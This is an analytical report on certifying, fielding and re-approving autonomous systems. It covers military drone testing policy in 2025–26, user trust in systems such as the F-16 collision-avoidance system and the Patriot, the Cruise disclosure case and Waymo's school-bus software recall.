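The certifier and the accrediting official both need the cliff robot to avoid the edge, the certifier for safety and the official for performance, but their other requirements differ. A certifier may accept a robot that stops whenever there is doubt. Suppose it makes 40 trips a day and stops needlessly on one in ten. It never falls, so it keeps its certificate, but four times a day a storekeeper has to walk across the depot to restart it. Eventually somebody will probably find a way to switch off the sensor, and the robot will become dangerous because of a performance problem that the certifier had no reason to examine.

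Both authorities can also miss a problem when each relies on the other. Suppose the robot stores its speed limit of 0.5 metres per second as a setting. The certifier treats the limit as fixed because changing it requires a password. The security official accepts a weak password because the certified robot stops before every edge anyway. An intruder, or a storekeeper in a hurry, then doubles the limit. At one metre per second the robot needs 60 centimetres to stop, but its sensor reaches only 40 centimetres beyond the front wheel. The robot goes over the edge even when it approaches head-on, although both officials reasoned correctly from their assumptions.

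A single authority might have noticed that both arguments depended on the same setting. It would also save the developer from submitting much of the evidence twice. But if the roles were merged, an official who needed the robot would also judge whether it was safe enough, and might let that need influence the judgement. The United States abolished its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

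Merging the certification and accreditation authorities would also create unnecessary work. One certificate can serve fifty depots, each with its own network, routes and priorities. After a merger, either an official at each depot would have to understand the robot's brakes, or a central office would have to understand local conditions at every depot.

A cheaper remedy is to keep both authorities and have each list what it assumes about the other's work. One named person then checks that somebody has tested every assumption. In the example, the speed setting would appear on both lists, and the developer could fix the problem by storing the limit in the monitor's own circuit, where a password can't change it.

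### How much risk to accept for speed

Commanders who want systems early argue that waiting also puts people at risk. That argument is the basis of a memo on counter-drone systems that Pentagon head Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approvers must issue interim or conditional approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. If another service or agency has already cleared a component or use, approvers must use its paperwork to speed up their own decision. The memo also aims to cut the time for network approval of tested systems to days or weeks.

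Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo does not authorise compromises to public safety, according to the department's release, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

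Reusing an approval makes sense only when the use is the same. A radio jammer that is safe at a desert base could cause serious trouble beside a civilian airport. The memo partly addresses this by letting the services skip a second weapons-safety review only for the same system, configuration and use, and only if no material change has created a new risk. The incentives still seem to favor approval, because an official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, while neither account mentions a similar duty for an official who approves one.

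Testers worry about limits that nobody has found yet. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that an impatient "fail fast" culture produces fragile systems that fail in ways that affect safety. It describes a system that commanders want for an upcoming combat operation. The system has not been tested in some of the expected conditions and has already behaved in unintended ways several times, but using it immediately could save lives. The guidebook leaves open whether using it would be ethical.

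A rough calculation shows how the harm from delay can help decide the amount of testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit sends out one supply convoy a day and that each has a 1 per cent chance of causing one death. Driverless trucks could replace each convoy with three journeys. Over 90 days, the convoys would cause 0.9 deaths on average, and the trucks would make 270 journeys. The trucks are the better choice if they cause, on average, less than one death per 300 journeys.

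If the trucks have completed 300 test journeys without a death, the rule of three excludes only death rates above about one in 100 journeys. At that rate the trucks would cause 2.7 deaths in 90 days, three times as many as the convoys. Excluding rates above one in 300 would take 900 journeys without a death. The remaining 600 would take a month at 20 a day, and the convoys would cause about 0.3 deaths in that time.

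A commander who believes the trucks are much safer than one death in 300 journeys can reasonably object to the extra month. The testers can reply that nobody has measured this yet. The calculation also treats all deaths alike, although commanders have more authority to accept risks for their soldiers than for villagers along the road. An interim approval could satisfy both sides, for instance by allowing the trucks only on an empty stretch of desert where they have already been tested. It should have an end date, because otherwise nobody has much reason to finish the tests.

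### How quickly fielded drones have performed

The Predator is the best argument for accepting a system that testers have rejected. It stayed in service until 2018, and its users learned to work around many of its limits. But the testers had good reason to be concerned. A 2003 Pentagon study put the Predator's rate of serious accidents at about 32 per 100,000 flight hours, roughly ten times that of the F-16. Commanders could tolerate this rate mainly because the crews were on the ground.

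Ukraine's naval drones are a more recent success. They first attacked Russian ships at Sevastopol in October 2022, eight months after the full-scale invasion began, and by 2024 they had helped drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet from the port. People steered most of them remotely, so they are better evidence for the value of fielding systems quickly than for the reliability of autonomous systems fielded that way.

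American efforts to field autonomous drones quickly have had more trouble. The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then, according to press reports. Reuters reported that in a naval test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled and another hit it. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Both accidents happened in tests, which are meant to reveal such faults, but the navy was already buying one of the designs in quantity.

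The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukrainian users had abandoned the Altius, an attack drone made by the American company Anduril, because it crashed and missed its targets. Anduril says failures in testing are a normal part of fast development. That is a fair defence of a test programme, but a weaker defence of a weapon that soldiers already depend on.

These cases are too few and too different to show how much testing is best, but they suggest that early fielding is easiest to justify when a failure destroys only the machine and a person remains in control. An autonomous boat moving among crewed ones meets neither condition.

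### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which had given the Predator a failing assessment, to shrink from about 94 people to 46. He said the change would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. The office's legal duties stayed the same, so fewer people now have to examine systems that are harder to test. For major programmes, the office still has to approve any exceptions to the manual on autonomous systems. The armed services' own test agencies do most of the testing, but they answer to the services that want the equipment.

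On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while requiring rigorous testing and reliable, controllable systems. It gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence until 3 October to submit standard test methods for review. Such methods could help fill the gap that the manual leaves around generative AI. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

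The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. Earlier in 2026, the AI developer Anthropic had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Pentagon policy requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use". A government can reasonably insist on making the final decision about military operations. Even then, an accrediting official needs to know where a model is unreliable, and the supplier may know this better than anyone.

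The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year. The Pentagon appears not to have published a revision by early December, so outsiders can still examine only the 2023 text. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does require rigorous tests of AI in weapons, but it leaves the methods to other documents.

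In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects can't represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. A good team should also find risks. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because interim approvals depend on someone monitoring the system after deployment.

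The Pentagon is also reorganising the people who build and test these systems. In July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to senior leaders. On 30 September, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial capability by 1 October. The command does not exist yet, and accounts differ on whether creating it requires legislation. Vincent reports that it does, while National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law but may need Congress for its budget and buying powers.

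For now, National Law Review expects the new manager's office to handle developmental testing and a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Operators and testers who work together can find and fix faults quickly, which is probably the best reason for the arrangement. But the organisation that wants the drones would also judge whether they work, and the outside office meant to check that judgement has lost half its staff.

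## Whether approval gives users good reason to trust

Most sailors who operate a newly approved drone will never read its test reports. They have to decide how closely to watch it based on how it behaves and the fact that somebody cleared it for use. An approval helps them only if it leads them to rely on the drone in situations it can handle and to watch it closely in others.

### Trust, trustworthiness and credibility

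Trust is a user's readiness to rely on a system when something could go wrong. A system is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Its credibility rests on what a user can judge from outside, such as the maker's reputation, a certificate or last week's performance. A badly tested robot from a famous company may therefore have far more credibility than a thoroughly verified one from an unknown company.

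For conventional machines, trustworthiness mostly means reliability. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) adds that when a machine makes its own decisions, users also want to know that it decides for their benefit. A delivery robot that reliably saves time by cutting across people's feet would not meet this second requirement.

A user's trust is calibrated when their reliance on a system matches how well it works in the conditions at hand. There are two ways to get this wrong:

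| | The system is reliable here | The system is unreliable here |
|---|---|---|
| **The user relies on it** | Justified reliance | Misuse |
| **The user doesn't rely on it** | Disuse | Justified caution |

In Giardina's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, the Air Force psychologist Joseph Lyons gives an example of misuse: people following a satellite navigator into a lake. Failing to use automation can also kill people. In ASASI's talk *Distrust of Automation* (2021), military researchers cited a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed seven US Marines and four guardsmen, and asked why crews are reluctant to use the automation they have.

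The reliability a user needs depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cliff robot falls on one in 2,000 trips past an open stairwell, and that each fall destroys £4,000 of parts but hurts nobody. An unattended trip then costs £2 on average. If a storekeeper's time to walk beside the robot costs £1.50, she should accompany it. If the depot fits a gate that cuts the falls to one in 20,000, the average loss is 20p and she should let it travel alone. She therefore needs to know about the gate, which she can't learn from a certificate on the wall.

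### From verification to a user's trust

Engineers often claim that verification gives a machine credibility through certification. Verification produces evidence, but users can't inspect it, so they rely on the certificate. That makes sense only if they have grounds for believing that the certifier was competent enough to recognise a bad machine and independent enough to refuse it.

Approval doesn't always give users good reason to trust a system. Some users don't need the certificate because they can watch the machine all day. A storekeeper, for example, may know better than the safety board how often the robot stops for no reason. Others rely on the certificate but misread its scope. A passenger who hears that an American driverless car "meets all federal standards" could easily assume, wrongly, that those standards cover its driving.

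Users can also misjudge the certifier. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, passengers had little reason to ask who had checked the aircraft for the FAA. Conversely, users may distrust a competent authority without good reason.

The value of a certificate to users depends heavily on the certifier's willingness to refuse bad machines. Suppose half the machines that developers submit are good, and the certifier passes 95 per cent of those. If it also passes 10 per cent of the bad ones, about 90 per cent of certified machines are good. If it passes 80 per cent of the bad ones, only 54 per cent are, which is little better than the 50 per cent among all submitted machines. Both certificates look the same to a customer. Publishing refusals would help customers tell them apart, but only partly, because a strict certifier may also discourage bad applications and so have few refusals to publish.

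### What F-16 pilots learned to trust

The Air Force's ground collision avoidance system, which takes the controls from a pilot about to hit the ground, is unusually useful for studying trust because its users risk their lives and can switch it off.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 experimental test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. The strongest influence on the pilots' trust was the system's ability to avoid false alarms. To measure what pilots would count as a false alarm, the system's designers had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their limit of comfort and rate their anxiety. The designers then had the system act only after that limit but before the last moment at which a recovery would clear the ground. They called the time between these two points the "nuisance budget".

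A longer study followed operational pilots from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results:

| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Reported activation rate | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | Highly variable, "moderate at best" |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | Very high and universal |

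In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors had made them uncertain, and some units flew with it switched off. Stories of saves then spread. According to Lyons, the tipping point was the cockpit video of the unconscious student over Arizona, which the Air Force declassified and released in 2016.

The system had been approved and was in service throughout, so the approval can't explain why trust rose. The video may not account for the whole rise either, because over the same period the Air Force added the system to pilots' training, had them practise the recovery manoeuvre by triggering it themselves, and prepared a fix for a new kind of nuisance activation. The number of participants also fell by almost half, and the pilots who stopped answering may have been less keen on the system.

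The first-year findings partly support the argument from certification. The test community's high standing helped, so pilots did care who had checked the system. They also forgave errors more readily when somebody explained the cause. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that attributing faults to hardware helped pilots trust the system, and that activations did not damage its reputation. This qualifies the test pilots' emphasis on false alarms. An unexplained false alarm makes the whole system seem unpredictable, but a pilot who knows that a faulty sensor caused it can get the sensor repaired.

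Ho and colleagues judged that pilots mostly trusted the system appropriately, with healthy scepticism. Universal trust two years later isn't necessarily better calibrated. A video of a save is vivid evidence that the system can work, but it doesn't show how often the system fails, and pilots are less likely to share footage of a crash it didn't prevent.

Pilots also began to use the safety system as a flying aid. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as an automatic recovery approaches. Test pilots liked the arrows because they made the system predictable, but Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might use them to fly closer to the ground. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they always had. By the third year, units had built the arrows into training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at targets on the ground). This may be safe, but the people who approved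 the system should know about it.

### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was the enemy's.

The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had spent the preceding 12 years training its Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some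 of their skills in keeping track of aircraft had atrophied. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss reported that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

That training would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and the crews engaged only nine enemy missiles. The crews left more than 99.99 per cent of the friendly sorties alone, but two of the 11 targets they engaged were friendly, or nearly one in five. If the crews had engaged 900 missiles and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about one in 450. An operator who sees "missile" on the screen therefore needs to know how common missiles are that day as well as how accurate the software is.

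Blaming the shootings on gullible operators would be unfair, because the crews did what the Army had taught them, and the misplaced trust was at least as much the Army's as theirs. The equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and batteries had weak links to other units, so a crew that doubted the screen had little else to go on. Hawley (2017), who led the Army's later efforts to improve operators' vigilance, attributes the shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

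The identification equipment had also performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the problem never got enough support for a robust fix. It called for software, displays and training that would give operators more control. According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, Army researchers had already recommended the same, along with a fresh look at the expertise crews need. More control helps only if operators also have time and independent information.

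A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds the Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Board's report had validated that the system performed as designed. Even if that is right, that assurance would have been little use to a crew who needed to know that the design didn't suit a sky full of friendly aircraft.

### What Cruise left unsaid

Approvers have to rely mostly on evidence from the developer. On 3 October 2023, the day after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise met state and federal officials to discuss the crash. By then about 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise played a video that included it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing that part, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. This account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated on behalf of Cruise and its owner, General Motors.

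California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that it had seen only the footage up to the car's first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Candour might therefore not have saved the permits, but it might have limited the dispute to a correctable software fault.

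Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership at Cruise and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the company had set out to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 fine in a settlement with federal prosecutors. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

The effect on the wider public is less clear. In surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA), 68 per cent of US drivers said in early 2023 that they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 66 per cent said so a year later, after the crash and its aftermath. The surveys show no sign of a national collapse in confidence, but they could easily miss a loss of confidence in San Francisco or in Cruise itself, because the question covers every company and fear was already high.

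### Whether certificates change people's minds

Mousavi and colleagues expect people to be more likely to trust a robot if someone can prove that it always works reliably and for their benefit. People would certainly be justified in trusting it more. Experiments can test whether they actually do, but the best-known ones concern AI software in general, not cars or robots.

Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people and found that certification labels for AI raised both trust and willingness to use the systems. In an online experiment, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found that seals of approval generally made no difference, although trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted verification, but found seals based on it the hardest to understand.

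The second result fits the argument from certification quite well, because it suggests that a certificate draws its credibility from the certifier. If so, a new body certifying driverless cars can't expect its seal to persuade anyone until people have some reason to respect the body itself. But neither study asked people to risk anything on their answers, and a person who ticks "more willing to use" might still not get into the car. The connection is uncertain even among professionals. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026) noted that it remained unclear how far stated trust matches actual use, and set out to test this with 17 military aviators in a simulator.

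Safety data haven't persuaded most people to trust self-driving cars either. In AAA's 2025 survey, 13 per cent of drivers said they would trust one, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, and 61 per cent were still afraid. By then, Waymo had published favourable crash comparisons covering tens of millions of miles. The survey doesn't show whether respondents doubted those figures or had never heard of them. Researchers could settle this cheaply by offering people a free ride, showing a random half of them the safety data or a certificate, and comparing how many in each group take the ride.

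If a certification label raises trust in good and bad systems equally, it reduces disuse but increases misuse, so a more persuasive label isn't always better. A more useful test would give some participants a certified system with a stated weakness and measure whether they rely on it less where the weakness matters.

### Trust by use and word of mouth

On a rival view, certification paperwork hardly matters, because people stop being nervous about a machine once they have used it safely or heard from friends who have. Few airline passengers could name the document that certifies the aircraft. The F-16 pilots' stories about saves support this view. *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors*, a survey of 142 of those pilots, also supports it, finding that how useful they thought the system was and how much they used it were strongly related. In 2025 the market research company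 J.D. Power reported that people who had ridden in robotaxis were far more confident in them than the general public, though people who are already confident are also more likely to take a ride.

This is probably how trust usually grows, but it helps users judge whether trust is deserved only when the faults are ones they meet often. Pilots, for example, were excellent judges of false alarms, and storekeepers soon know how often a robot gets stuck.

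Passengers cannot judge the risk of rare disasters from their own rides. Waymo's published figures come to about one reported injury crash per 1.5 million miles, so a passenger who rides ten miles a week would be in such a crash about once in 2,850 years. If the cars were ten times worse, it would be once in 285 years, and the passenger would almost certainly have the same pleasant experience and give friends the same advice. Word of mouth pools more rides, but people repeat striking stories more than accurate rates, so telling the two cars apart requires counting crashes across the whole fleet.

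Certification and experience therefore cover different faults, and a user needs both as sources of trust. But experience can also lead users to drop precautions that the certification relies on. After a robot has made a thousand trips without incident, a storekeeper may stop checking the rails by the stairwell, even though the robot's safety case depends on those checks.

### What users need to be told

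Knowing only that a system is approved doesn't help users calibrate their trust, because the approval is the same whether the floor is dry or wet. A card beside the cliff robot's charger would help more. It could state that the navy has approved the robot to carry spare parts on dry floors, that the robot stops at open edges but can't detect a stairwell under a dust sheet, and that it may stop needlessly. The card should also tell the storekeepers to check the rails each morning and never to switch off the sensor, and list whom to call about anything odd. When the robot does something strange, somebody should explain why, as engineers did for the pilots.

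Developers may resist listing a system's weaknesses because the list could frighten off customers, help a competitor or, for a weapon, help the enemy. The risk of helping an enemy is a reason to restrict who sees the list, but not to keep it from the crew. Long lists also go unread, so the developer has to select the failures that a user could do something about and leave the rest to the approver. One way to test the selection would be to have storekeepers read the card and then predict what the robot will do in ten situations, including a few in which it fails.

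Above all, drivers of partly automated cars need to know whether they still have to watch the road, and a product name can mislead them before they read the manual. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

A robotaxi passenger can do little with a list of failures except decline the ride, and a cyclist in the next lane doesn't have that choice. Both would benefit from a public record of crashes, known faults and restrictions that outsiders can check, kept by a regulator with the power to demand full video footage.

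## Keeping an approval valid when the system or its surroundings change

An approval covers one configuration (a particular set of software versions, hardware and settings) in stated conditions, so a change to the system or its surroundings can make it invalid. This approach works well for aircraft, whose designs change slowly. But a company that runs driverless cars may update its cars' software every few weeks, and the cars meet new roadworks and weather between updates.

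Many approvals also have an expiry date. The date prompts a review, but it is a poor guide to whether the evidence is still valid. A robot kept in storage for three years may need little more than a new battery, whereas one that gets a new route planner could behave quite differently the next day.

### What survives each kind of change

| Change | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to repeat |
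|---|---|---|
| Software update | Hardware tests; tests of functions the update can't affect | Tests of the changed function and of everything that uses its output |
| New hardware | Requirements; proofs that don't depend on timing or sensor accuracy | Timing, sensor and endurance tests; comparison of any learned component's outputs |
| New place or task | Checks that the software matches its design | Validation, hazard assessment and failure rates |
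| Learning in operation | Evidence for parts that learning can't alter, such as a separate monitor | Evidence about the learned behaviour, after every significant change |

A hardware upgrade doesn't always make a system safer. A faster processor changes the order in which parallel tasks run, so it could expose a deadlock like the one in Remote Agent.

A system's surroundings can also change without anybody deciding to deploy it somewhere new. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). At that point the cars had received only an interim remedy.

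A machine that learns in use changes its own configuration. Suppose the cliff robot adjusts its braking point after every stop. After a month on clean floors, it may brake later than it did in any test. The monitor that activates 29.5 centimetres from an edge is still valid, provided the learning can't change that distance or make the robot move faster than the monitor was designed for.

### A new planner after 100 million miles

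Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has covered 100 million miles without a serious failure, and the company then installs a new planner. The clean record is hypothetical, but Waymo's system passed that distance in July 2025 and was adding about two million miles a week that autumn, according to NHTSA.

By the rule of three, the record supports a failure rate below one per 33 million miles. If all the miles count towards a new version, that figure applies to it from the first day, even if the update makes the planner ignore red lights. If none count, even correcting a spelling mistake on the passenger's screen erases the record, and the company needs another 50 weeks of driving to recover the same figure. With weekly updates, no version would exceed two million miles, which supports only a failure rate below one per 670,000 miles.

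When a self-driving car gets a new planner, an impact analysis traces what the change can affect to determine which earlier evidence still applies. If the sensors and brakes are the same, the miles driven with the old planner still give an upper bound on how often they fail, provided the new planner uses them as the old one did. If the new planner drives faster past parked cars, the sensors have less time to detect a child stepping out, and their earlier record no longer applies.

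The company can also run a regression test, which checks whether the new version still handles cases that the old one did. Suppose it draws 30,000 encounters at random from its logs and both planners make the same decision every time. The planners then probably differ in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. At one encounter per mile, that still allows up to 100 different decisions per million miles. If one in a thousand of those caused a failure, the new planner would add 0.1 failures per million miles, more than three times the limit that the old record supported. Replaying logs also stops being realistic once the new planner acts differently, because the recorded drivers would have reacted.

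The old record can therefore still provide part of the evidence for the new fleet. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident in the old fleet, and 90 per cent confident that the new planner is no worse, can be at least 85 per cent confident in the new fleet. But the 90 per cent has to come from evidence about the change, not from miles driven with the old planner.

### Rules for changes

Aviation authorities expect the developer to analyse the impact of a change and repeat the affected checks. For learned components, this applies even if the model stays the same and only the on-board platform or development environment changes. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that an earlier certification does not carry over automatically. The FAA is starting with frozen models and leaving systems that keep learning in service for later.

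Under UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, an authority assesses a road vehicle manufacturer's process for managing software updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The manufacturer then decides whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If it doesn't, the manufacturer records its reasons and releases the update. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which can extend the approval or ask for more tests.

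The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a range of changes in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their risks. For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it for new makes of scanner and release the new version without another application, provided it still finds at least 92 per cent of strokes in a separate test set. Adding tumour detection would fall outside the plan because it would give the software a new purpose.

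The EU AI Act has similar rules, which don't apply yet. A high-risk system will need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Changes from continued learning won't count if the developer specified them beforehand and documented them for the original assessment.

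The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon if a modified version differs substantially from the approved one, for instance in its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings. A drone approved to attack radars at sea would probably need another review before it attacked radars near towns. Smaller changes after operational testing still require tests to confirm that safety features have not degraded.

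A predetermined plan seems the best of these for a system updated weekly. Senior officials can't review a weapon every week, and a full aviation-style analysis would often take longer than a week. The UN rule works well for updates to a car's music player, but many updates to driving software affect the approved function and would have to go to the authority.

A plan for a driverless car could list the settings that engineers may adjust, set the regression tests in advance, and require each version to run on a few cars before the rest. It could also require the company to restore the previous version if hard braking became more frequent. But somebody has to predict which changes are routine, and this is difficult. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a change that could easily have looked routine.

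### Waymo and the school buses

American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars sometimes drove on too early after a software release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo completed. The software already had features to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release, dated 20 August 2025 and widely deployed in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

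The features that moved the cars were old, and a change in another part of the software triggered them. An impact analysis limited to the prediction code could easily have missed the problem, but a regression test with cars waiting beside school buses might have caught it.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first case the company attributes to this fault, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. People outside the company were also finding violations. Austin's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In Atlanta, a Waymo came out of a side street and turned across the front of a stopped bus, close to children getting off. A media report about that incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Information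 Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that violations had become more frequent and found the cause. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule. The new software prioritizes waiting for a school bus over getting out of its way. The whole fleet had it by 17 November, about nine weeks after the faulty release became widespread. The fleet probably drove around 18 million miles in those nine weeks. Waymo believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

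The Austin district counted five more violations after 5 November, when Waymo told it that the updates were in place, although some of those cars may not yet have had the correction. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which a late update can't explain. The district had lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in early December, but this evidently did not solve the problem.

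On 20 November the district demanded that Waymo stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Four days later, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request (CBS News, 2025, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). Texas had barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars, and the state's own authorisation scheme did not start until the end of May 2026. Under that scheme, a company certifies in writing that its cars can obey traffic law (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

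On 3 December NHTSA asked Waymo for every relevant design change since March 2020 and any due in the next 120 days. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure needed to calculate a violation rate. A week later Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The recall put the fault on the public record, but all the vehicles already had the correction.

Waymo attributed 12 tickets to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. But Austin had documented 19 violations by 20 November, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025, a period that starts before the faulty release. Some of the violations therefore probably had other causes. The one on 12 January certainly did, because that was when a remote assistant misinformed the car. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed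 School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, says that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

Austin's tickets became less frequent. The district issued 19 in roughly the first three months of the school year and six in the next three and a half, up to early March, though holidays explain part of the drop. An Austin police official complained that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas about 98 per cent of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that term. This comparison is too harsh, because Waymo's fleet meets far more buses than one motorist does, but a fleet's main advantage is supposed to be that one correction reaches every car.

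NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 to examine whether the correction made in the earlier recall worked. It did so because most of the incidents it knows about happened after that correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin's tickets alone don't show that pattern, so NHTSA is probably counting incidents from other places or sources. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

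None of the violations that Waymo traced to the software fault caused a collision, but they happened often enough for a repair to be tested quickly. There had been 12 tickets in about seven weeks, so if a repair had no effect, the chance of two school weeks without a ticket would be only about 4 per cent. This method could not be used to check a repair for a fault that kills one person every 50 million miles.

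Regulators could also have narrowed the permission while Waymo worked on the problem, as California later did with its freeway ban. After that ban, Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and issued a recall over closed lanes, though it had not yet finished the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In the school bus case, a ban during school hours would have reduced the company's business somewhat but protected children until somebody had shown that the repair worked.

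### Systems that track their own assurance

Waymo's engineers found the software fault by noticing a rise in violations, which is a simple form of drift monitoring. A drift monitor compares a system's current data with the data used to approve it and raises an alarm when they differ too much.

Suppose the cliff robot records the average strength of its echoes each day and raises an alarm if the figure is more than three standard deviations from normal. If the daily figures follow a bell curve, a false alarm will occur about once a year. A new floor polish that shifts the average by three standard deviations triggers the alarm in about two days. A shift of one standard deviation takes about 44 days to trigger it, or 1,760 trips at 40 a day. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations cuts that delay to about six days, but a false alarm then comes every three weeks, and the storekeepers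 may start to ignore it.

A monitor like this can't detect when a familiar reading no longer means what it used to. A dust sheet over a stairwell returns a normal echo, so the robot's data show nothing unusual until it falls. Somebody has to catch such changes by checking the robot's conclusions against actual conditions, for example by regularly inspecting the floor along its route.

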